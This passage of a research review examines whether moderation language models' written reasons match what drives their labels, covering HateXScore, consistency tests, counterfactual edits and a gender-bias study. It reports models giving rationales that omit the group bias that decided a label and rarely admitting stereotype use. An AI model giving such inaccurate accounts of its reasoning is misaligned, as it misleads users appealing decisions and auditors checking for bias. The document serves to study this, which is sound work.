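P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*),

so the label can depend on the reason. If it writes the label first, the probability is

P(*y* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *y*),

and the reason comes too late to affect the label. A late reason can still be true, as when a person decides in an instant and then correctly explains why. An early reason can be false, because the model may ignore it when it produces the label.

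*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes HARE, a method that puts the reason first by having a language model name a post's target group and implied meaning before classifying the post. In OpenAI's guide, the model also reasons first, but the guide advises developers to "ask the model to decide, then justify briefly", and its sample output puts the rationale after the label. If a platform showed users only this rationale, they would see text that can't have influenced the label. The model can draw on its earlier reasoning when it writes the rationale, but the rationale won't necessarily match it.

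### Does the label depend on the reasoning?

Researchers doubted models' stated reasoning before these moderation models existed. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that when stereotypes drove a model's answer, its explanation often didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the reasoning written before them, and found that the dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models.

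*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for moderation. It studies models that screen chatbot prompts and replies. Na trained the same small Llama model on 127,465 examples, once with reasoning before the label and once with labels alone. F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. NVIDIA's model can run with or without reasoning, and its F1 on standard safety tests was 84.2 with reasoning and 84.8 without.

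Reasoning may influence labels even when accuracy stays the same, because two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still differ on many texts. Results for a newer model, in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), suggest that reasoning does have some influence. Switching on the reasoning mode changed labels, raising the score for one custom policy, on game development, from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowering the score for another, on film production, from 0.86 to 0.73.

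Na also had a moderation model generate its reasoning several times for each text and took the majority label. This label differed from the original for only 5.08% of the texts. In a second test, Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on the model's state when it gives the label. The probe gave about the same probability of "harmful", 0.67, near the start of the reasoning as at the end. Na concludes that the label is effectively set before the model reasons, and that the reasoning only justifies it.

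The resampling test can miss a model's reliance on its written reasoning. Suppose the label depends entirely on that reasoning, and for "I hate [IDENTITY]" the model always writes that the post attacks a protected group. The label would then be the same every time, just as it would be if the model ignored the reasoning. A better test would replace the reasoning with text that argues for the opposite label and check whether the label changes. The probe is more informative, but individual cases could change even if the average stays at 0.67.

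Even when a label depends on the written reasoning, the reasoning may omit a cause of the label. A model biased against [IDENTITY] could describe any post that mentions the group as contemptuous and then flag it for that reason. The reasoning would pass the test because editing it would change the label, but the bias would already have affected what the model wrote. Detecting that bias requires changing the post itself.

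### HateXScore

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, EACL, March 2026) automatically scores written explanations of hate-speech decisions. The score is the average of four components, each between 0 and 1.

| Component | What earns a high score | Does it test the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-type check | the explanation contains a clear conclusion | no |
| Quotation faithfulness | masking the quoted words changes the probability of "hateful" | yes |
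| Target-group identification | the explanation names a group from a chosen list and ties it to the hateful content | no |
| Consistency check | a "hateful" label comes with a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a named group | only through the quotation score |

Only quotation faithfulness measures whether the explanation is faithful; the other metrics assess the quality of the argument. For a text that the model labels hateful, quotation faithfulness is |*p* − *p*ₘ|, where *p* is the probability of "hateful" for the full text and *p*ₘ is the probability with all quoted words masked. This is close to comprehensiveness and has the same limitation. If an explanation quotes both "hate" and [IDENTITY], the score is 0.9 for both classifiers A and B, so it doesn't test the claim that the hatred is directed at the group.

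The other components can give a less faithful explanation a higher score. One of Hu and Lee's examples is a post that contains a slur for white people and condemns the Ku Klux Klan. An explanation that quotes the slur and names white people as its target scores 1.0, while the same explanation without the target scores 0.5. But if the classifier reacts only to the slur, the shorter explanation is more faithful.

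The formula for texts labelled harmless, 1 − |*p* − *p*ₘ|, is also odd because it gives a high quotation faithfulness score to explanations that quote words that make no difference. For the classifier that scores "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" at 0.1 and the same sentence without "No" at 0.9, an explanation that quotes "No" gets only 0.2, even though that word makes the sentence harmless.

Hu and Lee applied HateXScore to seven language models on six datasets, including HateXplain, HateCheck, Latent Hatred, and collections in Chinese and Korean. The prompt asked for the explanation first and the label second. GPT-4o had the highest total on every dataset. These are the results of four models on HateCheck:

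| Model | Quotation faithfulness | Target-group identification | HateXScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.813 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.751 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.727 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.551 | 0.853 |

Gemma-27B named a target group slightly more often than GPT-4o, but masking the words it quoted had much less effect on the probability. Its explanations may have read well without identifying the words that mattered. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as a second insult in the text that kept the probability high.

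Hu and Lee's published figures don't match their formulas. On the Korean data, GPT-4o's explanations named a group 99.7% of the time and passed the consistency check 98% of the time. An explanation that names a group can pass only if the label is "hateful", so GPT-4o must have labelled almost every text hateful. Half of the texts were harmless, so its accuracy should have been about 50%, but Hu and Lee report 74%. Their software must differ from the formulas, or the averages must leave out some texts. The scores also depend on the prompt. LLaMA-8B's total on HateXplain fell from 0.827 to 0.477 when Hu and Lee added two worked examples.

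To validate the measure, three experts judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. Their agreement on quotation faithfulness had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.758 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which rose to 0.783 when HateXScore was added as a fourth judge. For target groups, kappa rose from 0.731 to 0.746. The measure therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But the experts saw only the text, the prediction and the explanation, so they had to guess whether the quoted words had influenced the label. Their agreement on quotation faithfulness is better evidence that the measure tests plausibility than that it tests faithfulness.

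The experts also labelled the posts themselves. When GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset, they agreed with the model in 74.8% of the cases where its explanation scored above 0.5, and in 22.7% of the other cases. Hu and Lee suggest using high scores to find mislabelled posts. That could work, but the experts had read the explanations first, so good arguments may have persuaded them.

### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

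Another approach is to question the model about its reasons after it gives them. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) did this with three Llama models and Ministral-8B on five datasets, including HateXplain and Civil Comments. They first asked whether a text was toxic and why. Then they showed the model its own list of reasons and asked whether more were needed. If the model had called the text toxic, they also asked whether each reason was enough by itself.

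The largest model, Llama-70B, answered that its complete list of reasons was sufficient for more than 90% of the texts. Llama-8B answered the same for about 40% to 60% of them, but it gave additional reasons at least 80% of the time. All four models scored poorly on single reasons. On HateXplain, Llama-8B had the highest score, 0.372 out of 1, and Llama-70B scored 0.115.

Some of the low scores for single reasons may result from how the test is designed. Mothilal and colleagues assume that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient alone, because any one violation makes a text toxic. This assumption fits a post with two separate insults, but not "I hate [IDENTITY]" under a hate-speech policy. If a model lists "expresses hatred" and "mentions a protected group" as two reasons, neither is sufficient alone, and the model is right to answer "no" when asked whether each one is.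 The scores also combine the model's answers with its confidence and with how new its additional reasons are.

Consistency also does not establish faithfulness, because a model could remain consistent with every reason it gave even if none of them had influenced the label. Mothilal and colleagues chose this method partly because it is hard to write meaningful altered versions of a toxic text, but HateCheck shows that this can be done for posts whose meaning depends on a combination of a few words.

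### Testing a reason by changing the post

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a general test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tester inserts a word into a text and asks the model for a new label and explanation. If the label changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation has left out a cause. An explanation that repeats the whole text would always pass, so a later version measures the correlation between a word's effect on the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it.

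For hate speech the test can be more specific. Suppose a model flags "I hate [IDENTITY]" because, according to its stated reason, the post expresses hatred of a protected group. If hostility and target really matter jointly, the model should give these labels:

| Sentence | What has changed | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate [IDENTITY]" | nothing | hateful |
| "I love [IDENTITY]" | the hostile word | not hateful |
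| "I hate Mondays" | the target | not hateful |
| "I hate [OTHER IDENTITY]" | the group, which the policy also protects | hateful |
| "We hate [IDENTITY]" | a word that the reason doesn't mention | hateful |

A classifier that reacts to the identity term alone fails on the second sentence, and one that reacts to "hate" alone fails on the third. A classifier that reacts to either word, like classifier B, fails on both. The last two sentences can reveal causes that the reason leaves out. The test also works for reasons that refer to outside knowledge. If a model flags the bubble tea sentence because of the slave trade, replacing "Atlantic" with "Pacific" should remove the flag.

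The test uses complete sentences, so it avoids the gaps that make masked text hard to interpret, but it has other problems. If a post contains two insults, changing one may not change the label, so the tester has to change both. A word can also greatly affect the probability without changing the label. And in a long post, nobody can try every replacement for every word that the reason doesn't mention.

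No published study seems to have run the whole test on hate speech, but much of the material needed for it exists. Wang and Song count 600 pairs of HateCheck texts in which a small edit changes the correct label and 1,446 in which it doesn't, though they used these pairs to check labels rather than reasons.

The reasons an accurate classifier gives should usually predict how it labels other versions of a sentence, because a correct account of why the sentence is hateful also predicts the correct labels. The four models that Wang and Song tested made few errors on HateCheck, so their labels on simple sentences mostly depended on both the hostility and the target. Errors are more informative because a plausible reason can then fail to match the model's behaviour.

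### The same sentence about women and about other groups

Wang and Song ran the part of the test that replaces one protected group with another and asked each model for a reason along with its label. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

The models' written reasons didn't explain why they labelled similar sentences differently. Hy4 didn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" and wrote that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" and lacked dehumanisation or calls for violence. Hy4 did flag the same sentence about trans people, which also addresses one person and lacks both, so the labels differed because of the group named and not because of the features in Hy4's reason.

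When Hy4, DeepSeek or GLM-5.3-Flash missed a hateful sentence about women, the model denied that it targeted a group or treated it as a personal matter in 56% to 73% of the reasons. When the same models correctly flagged the same sentences about other groups, they did so in at most 7% of the reasons. Wang and Song identified these phrases with fixed search patterns, which may have missed or misclassified some reasons, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain.

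The reasons could be incomplete rather than false. Perhaps Hy4 interpreted the sentence about women as personal and labeled it on that basis. The reason would then be correct, but it would leave out that the interpretation depended on the group, which an auditor looking for bias needs to know.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank only slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek still labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful, because the writer "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". It labelled the same threat as hateful when it was aimed at any of the other six groups.

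Hy4 also gave a reason that was probably faithful. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and once it was in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had flagged before. Its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". Wang and Song had changed only the prompt, so the new text must have caused the new labels, as the reason implies. Adding immigrants to the list and checking whether Hy4 flags the sentences again would settle the matter.

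These results cover only four models and short English templates, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. They are still the clearest evidence that a moderation model's stated reason can leave out the word that decided the label.

Asking a model directly about bias has also worked poorly. Wang and colleagues, whose toxicity study found that Qwen3-4B almost never reported using stereotypes, put the same question to GPT-OSS-120B, which is from the model family OpenAI used to make gpt-oss-safeguard. It reported relying on bias or stereotypes in 399 of 4,000 cases. Swapping the group changed the probability of the predicted label by an average of 4.4 points in those cases and 2.4 points in the others, so its answers were somewhat informative, unlike Qwen's. Qwen did better when it had to name the five words behind a prediction. Swapping the group changed the probability by 3.6 points when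 the list contained an identity term and 1.5 points when it didn't, but scores calculated from the model's gradients predicted these changes much better.

### Can an imperfect reason help a user to appeal?

A written reason may be useful to users even if it isn't faithful. Suppose a platform removes "It's nonsense to say that [IDENTITY] are nasty" and gives the reason that the post calls [IDENTITY] nasty. The user can reply that the post rejects that claim, and a reviewer can confirm this. The appeal succeeds even if the stated reason had nothing to do with the classifier's score. The legal duty to give reasons also mainly concerns the post and the rule, not how the model works. Na finds that reasoning adds no accuracy but accepts that a readable rationale has value for people who audit decisions.

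Na suggests letting a small classifier choose the label and generating a rationale only when somebody requests one. This would take far less computation, since reasoning before every label takes about 100 times as much. But if a second model generated the rationale, it would describe how that model interprets the post. A user could still use it to contest the decision, but it wouldn't help an auditor find out whether the first classifier flags every mention of [IDENTITY].

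False reasons can also harm users. If a classifier reacts to the identity term but the stated reason is a hostile tone, a user who rewrites the post more politely will see it removed again. A well-written reason may persuade a reviewer to uphold a wrong decision, as it may have persuaded Hu and Lee's experts to side with the model. There seem to be no studies of real appeals that compare decisions with and without written reasons, so it is unknown whether such reasons make appeals more successful.

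A platform could reduce the first risk by checking a reason before giving it to the user. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which a model proposes an edit to the text that would change its own label. For a removed post, the explanation might be that the platform would have allowed it without a particular phrase. The platform could check this by running the edited post through the same classifier to see whether it is still flagged.
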